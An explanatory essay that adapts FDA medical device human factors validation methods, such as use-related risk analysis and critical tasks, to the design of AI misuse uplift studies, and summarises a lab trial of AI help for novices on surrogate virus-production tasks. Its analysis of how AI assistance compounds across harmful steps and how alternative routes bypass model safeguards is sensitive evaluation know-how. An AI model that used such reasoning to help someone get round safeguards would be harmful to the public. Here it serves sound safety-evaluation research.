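# Medical device human factors validation testing as a model for AI misuse uplift studies

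## What device validation tests and AI uplift studies set out to show

A human factors validation test is a trial of a finished medical device with people like its intended users. They carry out the tasks on which safety depends, often in a simulated ward or home, while observers record what goes wrong. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without access to an AI model to measure how much the model changes their performance. Many uplift studies concern harmful tasks, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems.

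Device makers in the United States have had official written guidance on testing with users since at least 2000. Researchers who run uplift studies have much less guidance, and device testing looks like a natural place to borrow from, since in both cases researchers observe what people manage to do with a technology. But a participant's success, which is good news for a device maker, may be very bad news for an AI developer.

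### Why makers test devices with people

An infusion pump can deliver exactly the dose a nurse enters and still injure the patient, because the nurse misread the screen and entered ten times too much. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as guidance to industry, describes a less obvious case. A patient misunderstands how to calibrate a home-testing device and calibrates it wrongly, but does everything else correctly. Although no component has failed, the reading is wrong, and someone uses it to make a decision about the patient's health.

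Kaye and Crowley cite research suggesting that hazards from device use might be far more frequent and far more serious than those from device failure. They also cite an Institute of Medicine estimate that medical errors cause up to 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals, but this figure is only loosely relevant because, as they acknowledge, many of those errors had no direct connection with a device.

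Their argument about method is stronger. Engineers can find most component failures through conventional reliability analysis. User errors depend on what people expect a device to do, how much else demands their attention and whether they can hear one alarm among several, and a designer working on paper will miss some of this. So the maker has to watch people use the device. Asking them whether they like it is no substitute, because a shield over a critical control can make a device safer but slower and less pleasant to use.

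FDA's core guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), defines the terms used in this work. The user interface is every point where the user and device interact, including displays, controls and alarms as well as packaging, labels, instructions and training. A task is an action or set of actions that a user performs to achieve a specific goal. A hazard is a potential source of harm.

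A use error occurs when a user does something, or fails to do something, contrary to what the manufacturer expected, and the result differs from what the user expected. The result must also have caused harm or be capable of causing it, and device failure must not be its only cause.

FDA's definition of use error requires a result that the user did not expect. People who complete a harmful task with a model's help get the result they wanted, so their success is not a use error under that definition, however much damage it does. FDA does not draw this inference, but it follows from the wording. Device testers therefore look for a different kind of event from the one that worries AI developers.

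### The American guidance and the two standards

Kaye and Crowley's document came out on July 18, 2000. *Risk management* (2000), a notice in the trade publication The Gray Sheet, reported the document's position that final validation with realistic users is always necessary but need not be extensive if the maker has tested parts of the interface on a small scale throughout development. FDA replaced the document with the 2016 guidance, which describes three steps. The maker identifies the hazards that arise from use, takes measures to remove or reduce them, and then runs a human factors validation test to show whether the final design supports safe and effective use.

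The 2016 guidance left makers unsure what to send to FDA when they applied to market a device. FDA published a draft list the same day of device types with clear potential for serious harm from use error. FDAnews' *Guidance spells out human factors to consider when developing devices* reports that the list included infusion pumps, insulin delivery systems, ventilators and automated external defibrillators. FDA never finalized the list. It published a different draft in December 2022 and turned that draft into a companion guidance on May 29, 2026. FDA announced the companion guidance in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) and expected makers to be ready by August 1.

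At a public meeting in July, Andrea Fiala, an engineer on FDA's human factors team, explained how the agency's two guidance documents differ. The core guidance covers how to do human factors work during development. The companion covers how much of that work to report, and sorts submissions into three categories to decide this. Fiala said explicitly that a device's category determines how much the maker reports, but doesn't affect what testing the maker should do. FDA published the meeting transcript as *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

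She also said that FDA planned minor updates to the core guidance, and these followed on August 3, 2026. FDA's own page for the revised *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) confirms the month, the final status and an unchanged purpose. Two consultancies have described the contents. According to Research Collective, FDA made three changes:

- It updated the definitions and added new ones, among them harm, normal use, residual risk and the use-related risk analysis (a table of tasks, possible errors and resulting harms).
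- It shortened the section on documentation, which now sends makers to the companion guidance.
- It deleted the appendix that held a model report in eight sections.

Some of the rewording is slight. A task is now defined as one or more interactions with a device to achieve a desired result. Abnormal use, meaning deliberate violations that no reasonable interface design could prevent, is now defined as a conscious act or omission that violates normal use; the older definition referred to reckless use and sabotage. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) adds that "risk control measures" has replaced "risk management measures" throughout. Both firms report that the substance is unchanged. Makers should still identify critical tasks (those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or left out), reduce risk through design as far as possible,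 and validate with representative users from each user group. The firms' agreement that little changed is easier to believe because they sell compliance advice and would gain from bigger changes.

This guidance is not binding. The 2016 text explains that "should" means a recommendation, and that a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations. The binding duties come from FDA's Quality Management System Regulation. At the July meeting, Fiala and her colleague Anthony Maiorana pointed out that this regulation requires makers of certain finished devices to validate their designs, and that it incorporates an international quality standard that requires design inputs to include usability requirements. Still, the guidance has more influence in practice than its legal status suggests. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human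 Factors Information* that FDA has for years requested human factors information in some submissions, even when it was unclear which types of device needed testing.

Two further standards underlie the guidance. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, whatever the source of the hazard, and defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. FDA accepts this definition but gives more weight to severity for use errors, because their probability is very hard to determine and many of them are discovered only when someone watches the device in use. IEC 62366-1 covers usability engineering, the process by which a manufacturer designs and evaluates the interface so that people can use it safely. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a volume of symposium proceedings, says the standard requires the final evaluation to be done on the final version of the device or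 an equivalent. This requirement is harder to meet for an AI model than for a pump, because the developer may update the model during the study.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers who study the effects of AI on people have nothing as settled as this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the evaluation of advanced AI as a field with virtually no established standards of best practice, and offers 33 guidelines as a start. The paper acknowledges that these guidelines have not yet had a pilot test or a systematic review by the research community, but it is still the fullest account of how to build an uplift study properly.

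In the study, researchers recruit participants and then randomly assign them to work with or without AI. If they instead compared people who already use AI with people who do not, the AI users would probably do better, since early adopters tend to be more skilled and more motivated. Random assignment removes that explanation for a difference between the groups.

The control arm works without the model, and what its members may use instead is among the most important choices in the design. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them web search, documentation and the other resources that people ordinarily have. If they had only pen and paper, they would do badly, and the measured uplift would include help that a search engine could have supplied.

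The other arm gets the same resources plus the AI model. Ideally nothing else differs, and the workshop paper even suggests giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. Training complicates this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews in which researchers observed that participants often use the AI less than expected. Some participants did not know, for instance, that they could upload photographs of a laboratory experiment and ask for help. Most interviewees thought that participants in a safety test should be trained in AI tools or already know them. But if only one arm is trained, the result mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the training. Researchers can train both arms, or state that they are testing the model and the training together. The second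 option seems defensible for a study of misuse, since a determined person would take the trouble to learn.

Underuse of the model also complicates the analysis. The workshop paper recommends an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result, which counts all participants in their assigned arm, whether or not they used the model. This protects the comparison between the arms, but it estimates the effect of offering people the model, which may be well below the effect on someone who relies on it throughout. The measured difference also shrinks when members of the control arm quietly use a public chatbot.

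Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a surrogate task, a harmless one that needs the same skills. The study also needs an outcome, such as the share of participants who finish or the quality of what they produce, and the researchers should fix it before they see any data.

To turn outcomes into a single figure, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the AI model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

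A ratio of $U = 1$ means no uplift. One proposal is that studies be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for example $U \geq 5$. In a hypothetical study where 2 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it, $U = 5$ and the success rate rises by 20 percentage points. If instead 20 of 40 succeed without it and 30 of 40 with it, $U$ is only 1.5, but the rate rises by 25 points and more people gain the ability. When the outcome is a success rate and more than a fifth of the control arm succeeds, $U$ cannot reach 5 even if everyone with the model succeeds. Studies that report the ratio should therefore also report both rates.

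The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because the denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this case, an infinite $U$, as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if unaided people cannot do the task, but in a small control arm the absence of successes may be luck. If one in ten unaided people could succeed, a control arm of ten would still have no successes about 35% of the time.

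Vaccaro and colleagues would add another arm in which the AI model does the task alone. If the model does as well alone as with a person, the person was only passing on its answers.

### What "uplift" means, and how to read a result

The term "uplift" is disputed. The workshop paper avoids it as a main term because it presupposes that the effect is positive. Access to a model may leave people no better at a task or make them worse, and a researcher who has named the study after an improvement may design and report it accordingly. Its preferred term is "treatment effect", which covers change in either direction.

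It also documents how differently organizations use the word "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks in the real world. The AI company Anthropic has used it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant improvement from one version of a model to the next, not a change in human performance.

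The objection about direction is weaker for misuse, where only an increase in performance is worrying. Researchers don't need to drop the word "uplift" because of it. If uplift means the change in people's performance caused by access to a model, it can be negative, which answers most of the objection.

The workshop paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05, want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, and advise leniency when a study tests several hypotheses. They are more concerned about missing a model that enables a malicious user to cross a catastrophic threshold. With a fixed number of participants, a stricter significance threshold makes that mistake more likely. Their approach therefore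 seems better for studies of serious misuse, though a false alarm also does harm if it keeps a useful model off the market.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further than either. After an attempt to run volunteers through its protocol, it concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies and that recording how people use the AI is essential. Knowing how a novice recovers from an error could suggest a safeguard, such as having the model refuse to give specific instructions for operating certain laboratory equipment. FDA's guidance on device testing similarly asks for observation and interviews as well as counts of failures. But a record of how people used a model cannot show how they would have done without it.

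### Where the two methods part

No published paper seems to explicitly compare device validation with uplift studies. The closest is by Vaccaro and colleagues, who observe that researchers in human-computer interaction have run user studies for decades, almost always on benign tasks such as writing or medical decisions. They doubt that the lessons carry over easily to misuse studies, partly because those studies concern the worst case with a determined bad actor, while ordinary user research looks at typical people. They do not discuss FDA's validation tests, so any comparison between those tests and uplift studies has to be inferred from the two bodies of work.

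A device maker wants every participant to succeed, while researchers who study a harmful task hope that people with the model will do no better than people without it. If participants in a device test are bored, badly briefed or short of time, their extra failures count against the device, and the maker has to explain them or change the design. In an uplift study, the same failures can produce the result the researchers hope for and make a dangerous model look harmless. A task that everyone in both arms fails will show no uplift, whatever the model can do. Device tests can also understate risk, since Kaye and Crowley warn that studies with users are likely to reveal use-related hazards at a lower rate than real life does.

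The other difference is that an uplift study needs a control arm. FDA's definition of a human factors validation test mentions no comparison group, and the test rarely needs one. If 2 of 20 nurses set a pump to a dangerous dose, the maker must account for both failures, whether or not the nurses would have done worse with an older pump. But if 18 of 20 people complete a surrogate task with an AI model, researchers need a control arm to know how much the model helped. If 18 of 20 people in the control arm also complete the task with a search engine, the model has not raised the success rate. If only 2 do, it has multiplied the rate by nine.

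## Use-related risk analysis: listing tasks, errors and harms

Before running a validation test, a device maker has to decide which tasks participants will perform. It chooses them using a use-related risk analysis (URRA), a table of tasks, errors, harms and the measures against them. Researchers planning an uplift study need a similar analysis because they can't test a whole harmful sequence and have to choose which steps to examine.

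FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), draft guidance for makers of drugs that come with a device, advises starting the table early and updating it whenever the design changes or a new risk appears, even after the product is on sale. The 2016 core guidance contains the instructions for the analysis itself, and the August 2026 revision seems to have left them unchanged.

### Users, settings and interface

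The maker first lists who will use the device, where they will use it, and what they will see, hear and touch. Users include nurses and patients, and FDA also counts the people who install, clean, repair and dispose of the device. Users' eyesight, dexterity, memory, literacy and experience with similar products affect what they can do. For instance, diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves, which makes a glucose meter harder to read and handle.

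The place where a device is used can also cause errors. Low light can make a display hard to see, and if a room holds several models of the same device, someone may pick up the wrong one.

Whether an interface leads to errors depends largely on what users already expect. FDA gives the example of an electronic dial that turns the opposite way from older mechanical ones. The dial works as designed, but people who learned on the older kind are likely to turn it the wrong way.

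### Breaking use into tasks

In a task analysis, the maker divides the use of the device into a sequence of separate tasks and asks what could go wrong in each. FDA illustrates this with a hand-held blood glucose meter, which involves seven tasks:

1. Put the test strip into the meter.
2. Prick a finger.
3. Apply blood to the tip of the strip.
4. Wait for the result.
5. Read the value on the display.
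6. Interpret the value.
7. Decide what to do next.

Tasks 5 and 6 are separate because the errors in them need different remedies. Suppose the meter shows 52 milligrams per decilitre, which is dangerously low. One user misreads it as 92, which is normal. Another reads 52 correctly but doesn't know that it is low. Larger digits might prevent the misreading, but they wouldn't help the second user.

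For every task, the analyst considers what the user must perceive, work out and physically do. A user may fail to notice a signal, misinterpret it, or act at the wrong moment. In its 2024 draft, FDA points out that the simplest error is skipping the task. It also asks makers to consider repeated errors, because a mistake that does little damage once may do a great deal if the patient makes it every day.

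### The nine columns of the table

The maker then traces each error to the injury it could cause. The URRA table in the May 2026 guidance, which FDA staff showed at the July meeting, has nine columns. The table below shows them as rows so that three of the meter's tasks fit side by side. The tasks are FDA's, and the other entries are illustrative.

| URRA column | Applying blood | Waiting | Reading the value |
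|---|---|---|---|
| Task number | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| User task | Apply blood to the strip | Wait for the result | Read the display |
| Possible use error | Applies too little blood | Pulls the strip out early | Reads 52 as 92 |
| Hazardous situation | The meter shows a wrong value and the user relies on it | The user has no reading for another minute | A user with low blood sugar believes it is normal |
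| Potential harm | Wrong insulin dose, then dangerously high or low blood sugar | A second finger prick | Untreated low blood sugar, then a seizure or loss of consciousness |
| Severity of harm | Serious | Minor | Serious |
| Critical task | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk control measures | Meter detects a small sample and shows no value | Countdown on the display | Larger digits and a separate low-sugar alert |
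| Validation method | Bench test of the detector; simulated use to see whether users try again | Observation during the same simulated use | Simulated use with preset low and normal values |

The hazardous situation is the circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard, and the harm is the injury that may follow. FDA's 2022 draft of the guidance combined hazards and harm in one column. Separating them helps because a maker can intervene at either point. Larger digits make the misreading less likely, and a low-sugar alert may protect a user who has already misread the number.

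Makers choose their own severity scale, and FDA asked in its 2022 draft for a description of each level. The draft defines an injury as serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A critical task is one in which an error could cause serious harm, so the severity rating mostly determines the entry in the critical-task column.

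FDA's 2024 draft has a filled-in example for an autoinjector, a pen that injects a drug at the press of a button. A user who doesn't pull off the cap at first only delays a dose that isn't urgent, so the task is not critical. A user who releases the button before ten seconds have passed gets too little of the drug. FDA marks that task as critical because a single short dose may weaken control of the symptoms. (For these drug products the threshold is any harm, not just serious harm.)

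The maker then assigns measures against each error. FDA takes its order of preference from ISO 14971, the risk management standard. The first choice is a design that prevents the error, such as a connector that fits only the right part. Protective measures such as interlocks and alerts come second. Warnings, instructions and training come last, because a manual may not be at hand when the user needs it and users forget their training.

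An early analysis can change a product before anyone tests it. In a hypothetical case from FDA's 2024 draft, patients take one tablet a day for three days, then two a day for two days, then four a day for five days. The company realises that a patient who strays from this schedule could overdose and suffer liver damage, so it designs blister packaging to help patients take the correct doses.

The last column links each measure to the test that will check it. *Decision Point D and Other Changes*, a comparison of the draft and final guidance by the consultancy Healthcare Human Factors, reports that FDA added footnotes stressing that readers should be able to trace the tasks in the table through the rest of the human factors documents. At the July meeting, someone asked whether makers should leave the column blank for tasks outside the validation study. FDA's Anthony Maiorana didn't answer yes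 or no, but said that the table should cover both critical and non-critical tasks, and that the test should include every task needed for a natural workflow. The test would therefore include waiting for the meter's result, even though that task isn't critical. Some measures don't need a test with users. FDA's example is the force needed to remove a cap, which engineers can measure themselves.

### Working up from tasks and down from harms

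Makers commonly use two methods to fill in the table. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from the user's actions and ask where each could lead. FDA recommends that a team do this. The team might include a patient or clinician who has used the device, a design engineer and a human factors specialist. For the glucose meter, they might begin with a user who applies too little blood and follow the consequences forward to a wrong insulin dose.

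In fault tree analysis, the team starts with the wrong insulin dose and works back to its possible causes. The meter may have shown a wrong value, or the user may have misread or misunderstood a correct one. The team then traces each possibility to particular tasks. This can expose harms that require two errors together, which a team working through one error at a time could easily miss. FDA considers a good task analysis even more important here than in failure mode and effects analysis, because the tree has to cover every aspect of how people use the device.

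Makers can look up what has gone wrong with similar devices in complaint files, recall notices, journal articles and FDA's public database of device problems, so they don't have to imagine every error themselves. Training and sales staff often know where customers get stuck. FDA wants a new device's risk analysis to include every known use error that applies to it.

Even so, the team's written analysis will miss some errors, and FDA's guidance says that use error is often "surprising" to analysts. The team may know the device too well. A designer who has inserted a thousand test strips will struggle to imagine every way to do it wrong. FDA therefore wants makers to design the later simulated-use test so that it can catch errors nobody has listed.

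### Why severity outranks probability

The URRA table has no column for probability, even though both ISO 14971 and FDA's 2022 draft define risk partly in terms of probability.

But the omission fits FDA's preference for judging use errors by severity. An engineer can estimate a failure rate by running a hundred pump motors until they fail. There is no comparable way to find out how often people will misread a new glucose meter before anyone has used it, and a team can't estimate the probability of an error it hasn't thought of. However, it can usually say how bad the injury from a listed error would be.

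A guessed probability can lead a maker to rank errors in the wrong order. Suppose the maker scores each error's severity from 1 to 10 and multiplies it by a guessed probability. One error has a severity of 10 and a guessed probability of 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.001. Another has a severity of 2 and a guessed probability of 1 in 1,000, which gives 0.002, so the milder error ranks higher. If the guess for the severe error was ten times too low, its true score is 0.01 and it should have ranked first, as it would have if the maker had ranked by severity.

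This approach gives a rare error as much attention as a common one if both could cause the same injury. For a device maker, the drawback is mostly some unnecessary work on rare errors, which seems reasonable.

### The same table for a harmful sequence

FDA wrote the URRA for medical products and doesn't discuss harmful sequences. The table below adapts the URRA to a sequence of four lettered steps. The entries and percentages are invented. Each percentage is the share of people without AI help who complete the step after reaching it.

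| Step | Evidence on where people fail | Complete it without AI | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: find published information | Earlier search exercises | 90% | Model refuses, though a search engine may still help | Written task |
| B: plan the work | Planning exercises and interviews with specialists | 50% | Model refuses to plan | Planning exercise for a surrogate task |
| C: do hands-on work and correct mistakes | Records from training courses | 10% | Model refuses to troubleshoot; developer limits access | Supervised surrogate task |
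| D: carry out a step too dangerous to stage | Specialists' judgement | Unknown | As for C, plus controls outside the model | None; analysis only |

The task column carries over to uplift studies almost unchanged. The analyst can also keep FDA's division of tasks into perceiving, working out and doing, which helps show where a model could make a difference. A model may be able to explain from a photograph what has gone wrong, but it can't steady someone's hand. A list of steps assumes a single route to the harm, and a low success rate at one step offers little protection if there is an easier way around it. Fault tree analysis is a useful check for such alternative routes.

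FDA's table has no column for evidence, but device makers collect evidence when they look up known problems. A table for a misuse study should have one because records of failed attempts at serious harm are likely to be scarce, so much of the table will be based on specialists' opinions. Specialists may misjudge which steps are hard for a novice, for much the same reason that device analysts fail to foresee some of what users do.

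An analysis of AI misuse keeps the control column, but the controls are meant to stop the model from helping. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model is the closest equivalent to designing a use error out of a device. Refusals and access limits resemble protective measures. Warnings and instructions, already the weakest measures for devices, are nearly useless against someone who wants to cause the harm. The test column still lists the exercise for each step, usually a surrogate task.

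The columns in between no longer work. A mistake at step C now prevents harm, so the error column lists things that protect people. The hazardous-situation column stays mostly empty because nobody is in danger while a person reads at step A. The harm and severity columns each have the same entry in every row, because all four steps lead to the same final harm. Researchers can still use severity to compare harmful sequences, and occasionally a single step may determine how many people get hurt. But they usually can't use severity to choose which step to study, and the critical-task column, which depends on severity, would have a "yes" in every row.

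The analyst has to ask instead how far each step holds people back. In the invented example, the share of people who get through steps A to C without AI is:

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.045$$

Suppose 90% of people complete step A unaided, 50% complete step B and 10% complete step C. If the steps are independent, 4.5% of people complete all three. If a model made step A certain to succeed, that share would rise only to 5%. Perfect help at step B would double it to 9%, and perfect help at step C would raise it to 45%. More generally, if a share $p$ of people complete a step unaided, help at that step alone can multiply overall success by at most $1/p$.

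This figure is only an upper limit. If people fail at step C because it takes manual skill, a model may help little there but a great deal with the planning at step B. The analyst therefore needs to judge both how often people fail at a step and whether they fail because they lack something a model can supply.

Probability therefore belongs in the table again, because uplift depends on how often people succeed unaided. Researchers can measure this in the control arm, at least for steps they can test. Before the study, they can only guess, as the device maker does. If 60% of people could complete step C unaided, rather than 10%, help could multiply the success rate there by at most about 1.7 instead of 10, and step B would have more room for uplift. A small pilot would be worth running before researchers choose which steps to study.

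### Steps that nobody can stage

FDA allows makers to use analysis to study hazardous situations that are too dangerous for simulated-use testing, but it doesn't explain how much analysis is enough. Analysis is no better at finding surprising errors in these situations than in others, yet makers have to rely on it in some of the cases where missing an error could do the most damage.

Device testers can often remove the risk to patients by having a nurse practise on a manikin or with the power switched off. This doesn't always work for a harmful sequence, because a realistic rehearsal of step D could teach participants how to do it. Researchers may be able to split the step into parts and find surrogate tasks for some of them, but for the rest they have to rely on specialists' judgement and any existing records.

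The cautious assumption that everyone who reaches step D completes it gives an upper limit on how many people finish, but it can hide part of the uplift. Suppose that the model raises success at step C from 10% to 50% and changes nothing at A or B. The share of people who get through the three tested steps then rises from 4.5% to 22.5%, a ratio of 5. If everyone completes step D in both arms, the ratio for the whole sequence is also 5. But if 20% complete it without the model and 40% with it, the shares who finish are 0.9% and 9%, a ratio of 10.

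Researchers should therefore report the result for the tested steps separately from their judgement about step D. They should also give a range for the whole sequence that allows for the possibility that the model also helps with step D.

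## Which tasks are critical when success is the danger

In the URRA, a task is critical if doing it wrongly or not doing it would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user. Device makers plan the rest of their testing around these tasks. FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, so a task can be critical because an error would leave a patient without treatment. The August 2026 revision seems to have kept this definition, since Research Collective doesn't list it among the changes.

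Participants in the validation test should perform every critical task. The maker groups the tasks into scenarios and defines success for each task before the test begins. If the tasks don't fit in one session, the maker can hold several sessions, with the same participants or others from the same user group. The test should include even an alarm that a nurse may face only once a year if the wrong response could kill the patient.

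Critical tasks also affect how much evidence FDA asks for. At the July meeting, FDA staff compared two changes to an implanted infusion pump. A larger drug reservoir affects no critical task, so the maker can submit a rationale instead of new validation test results. A new touchscreen for programming the pump does affect critical tasks, and the pump is complex and has a history of use errors, so FDA expects a new validation study. Staff said a new single-use blood lancet has critical tasks too, but it is simple and closely resembles lancets already on sale, so its maker can also submit a rationale.

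Under FDA's definition, a task is critical if doing it wrongly or leaving it out could cause serious harm. The reverse is true of a harmful sequence, where harm usually occurs only if a person does every step correctly.

### One error or five successes

Suppose a device has $n$ critical tasks, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the chances that a user makes a potentially harmful error on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that a user makes at least one is:

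$$P(\text{harmful error}) = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

With five tasks and a 5% chance of error on each, about 23% of users make a dangerous error on at least one. Eliminating errors on one task only lowers that to 18.5%, so a maker can't fix only the worst task.

For a harmful sequence, let $s_1$ to $s_n$ be the chances that a person completes each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is:

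$$P(\text{whole sequence}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n$$

The table shows what this means for five steps.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all five | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 3.1% | 1 |
| 90% at one step, 50% at the other four | 5.6% | 1.8 times |
| 70% at every step | 16.8% | 5.4 times |

A researcher who tested only the step that rose to 90% would see a jump of 40 percentage points. In the last row, no step rises by more than 20 points, yet people are three times as likely to finish as in the row above, because the gains multiply. An AI model that helps a little with every step can be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with one step, and a researcher who tests a single step could easily miss this.

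The same arithmetic can help the developer in a way that it can't help a device maker. If a safeguard made one of the five steps impossible, nobody would finish, however much the AI model helped with the other four.

### Limiting steps

If a fraction $p$ of people complete a step without AI help, then help at that step can multiply overall success by at most $1/p$. That maximum is 1.11 for a step that 90% of people already complete and 10 for a step that 10% complete. Researchers should therefore concentrate their testing on limiting steps, where people without AI help mostly fail.

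A device maker has to test a critical task even if nearly everyone gets it right, because a rare error may be fatal. But researchers studying misuse can often skip a step that nearly everyone gets right, or rely on existing evidence about it, much as the lancet maker does.

But researchers shouldn't skip too many easy steps. If 90% of the people who reach each of ten steps complete it, only 35% finish the sequence. An AI model that made every step certain to succeed would multiply the completion rate by 2.9, even though the most it could multiply success at any one step is 1.11. Before leaving out the easy steps, researchers should multiply these per-step ceilings together and check that the result is small.

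The limiting step can also change as AI models improve. In the earlier example, step C was the one to test because only 10% of people completed it. If a new model raises that to 90%, step B, at 50%, becomes the main obstacle, and help with it could double the share of people who finish. A study of the next model that tested only step C would find little room for further uplift.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

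Multiplying the success rates for each task gives the share of participants who complete the whole sequence, provided each rate is measured among those who completed all the earlier tasks. Researchers often have only the rates among all participants, and multiplying those is correct only if success at each task is independent of success at the others.

In practice, people who succeed at one step are usually more likely to succeed at the others, because the steps require some of the same skills. A careful, patient person will probably do better at all of them. In the extreme case, the same half of the population succeeds at all five steps, so 50% finish, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent. Raising the success rate at one step to 90% then doesn't increase the number who finish, because the extra people still fail at the other four. Raising it to 70% at every step, with the same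 people succeeding throughout, multiplies the completion rate by only 1.4, compared with 5.4 for independent steps. Real sequences presumably fall between these extremes.

People can also try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds with chance $s$, independently of the others, the chance of succeeding within $k$ attempts is:

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

A step with a 10% chance per attempt looks like a serious obstacle, but someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting through. Now suppose an AI model doubles the chance per attempt to 20%. For a person with one attempt, the uplift ratio is 2. For a person with ten, success rises from 65% to 89%, and the ratio is only 1.4. (Attempts by the same person are rarely independent. Someone may learn from each failure, or may keep failing for the same reason.)

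Researchers therefore have to decide how many attempts a real attacker could make. FDA asks device makers to justify a similar choice about how many times each participant uses a device in a test. Participants testing a public defibrillator should use it only once, because a bystander in an emergency has no time to practise. Several uses may be appropriate for a device that people use often and learn gradually. Someone planning serious harm may have months to keep trying, although money, materials or the risk of discovery could still limit the number of attempts.

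A person may also have more than one route. Suppose they could replace two of the five steps with a single alternative that succeeds 40% of the time. Their chance of finishing would rise from 3.1% to 5%. An AI model that pointed out the alternative would provide uplift without improving anyone's performance on the original steps, so a study that tested those steps one by one would miss it. The alternative also weakens a safeguard on either of the steps it replaces, because a person can use it to bypass them.

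A team can divide the work. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of being able to do any step, and each step goes to someone who can do it, the team can do a given step 87.5% of the time and has a 51% chance of finishing all five. If the three worked separately, the chance that any of them finished would be about 9%. Raising everyone to 70% at every step multiplies a lone person's chance of finishing by 5.4 but the team's by only 1.7. A study of individuals could therefore overstate the uplift for an organized group while badly understating how often such a group would succeed.

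### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a large laboratory trial whether AI models helped novices with a workflow for building a virus. The trial used surrogate tasks with a virus that doesn't cause disease. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

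The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in AI models before the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two arms. The 76 people in the control arm could use the internet, including search engines and YouTube, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

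Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which arm a sample came from.

Participants had five tasks. The first was micropipetting, the accurate measuring of small volumes, and participants who hadn't passed it after ten days could move on anyway. The next three were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which formed the core sequence. The fifth was RNA quantification. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but they didn't need to succeed at cloning first because they received ready-made materials for virus production.

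The primary endpoint was completion of the core sequence. In the control arm, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed it, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the arm with AI models. The table gives the results by task. The counts for tasks other than cell culture are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
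|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

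None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a one-sided P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell culture is significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because access to the AI models may have affected who kept attending, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

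Another small weakness is that Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial ended, because they had given participants too little of a starting material to meet the original one. FDA's advice to define success before the test is meant to prevent such changes. But the researchers lowered the threshold before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either arm.

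Cell culture and cloning show why $1/p$ is only an upper limit. More than half the control arm managed cell culture, so it wasn't a limiting step, yet it showed the clearest sign of uplift. Participants with AI models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Cloning was a limiting step with room for a fivefold improvement, but the AI models produced no improvement. Participants had to work out which materials to use, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with AI models first requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the control arm.

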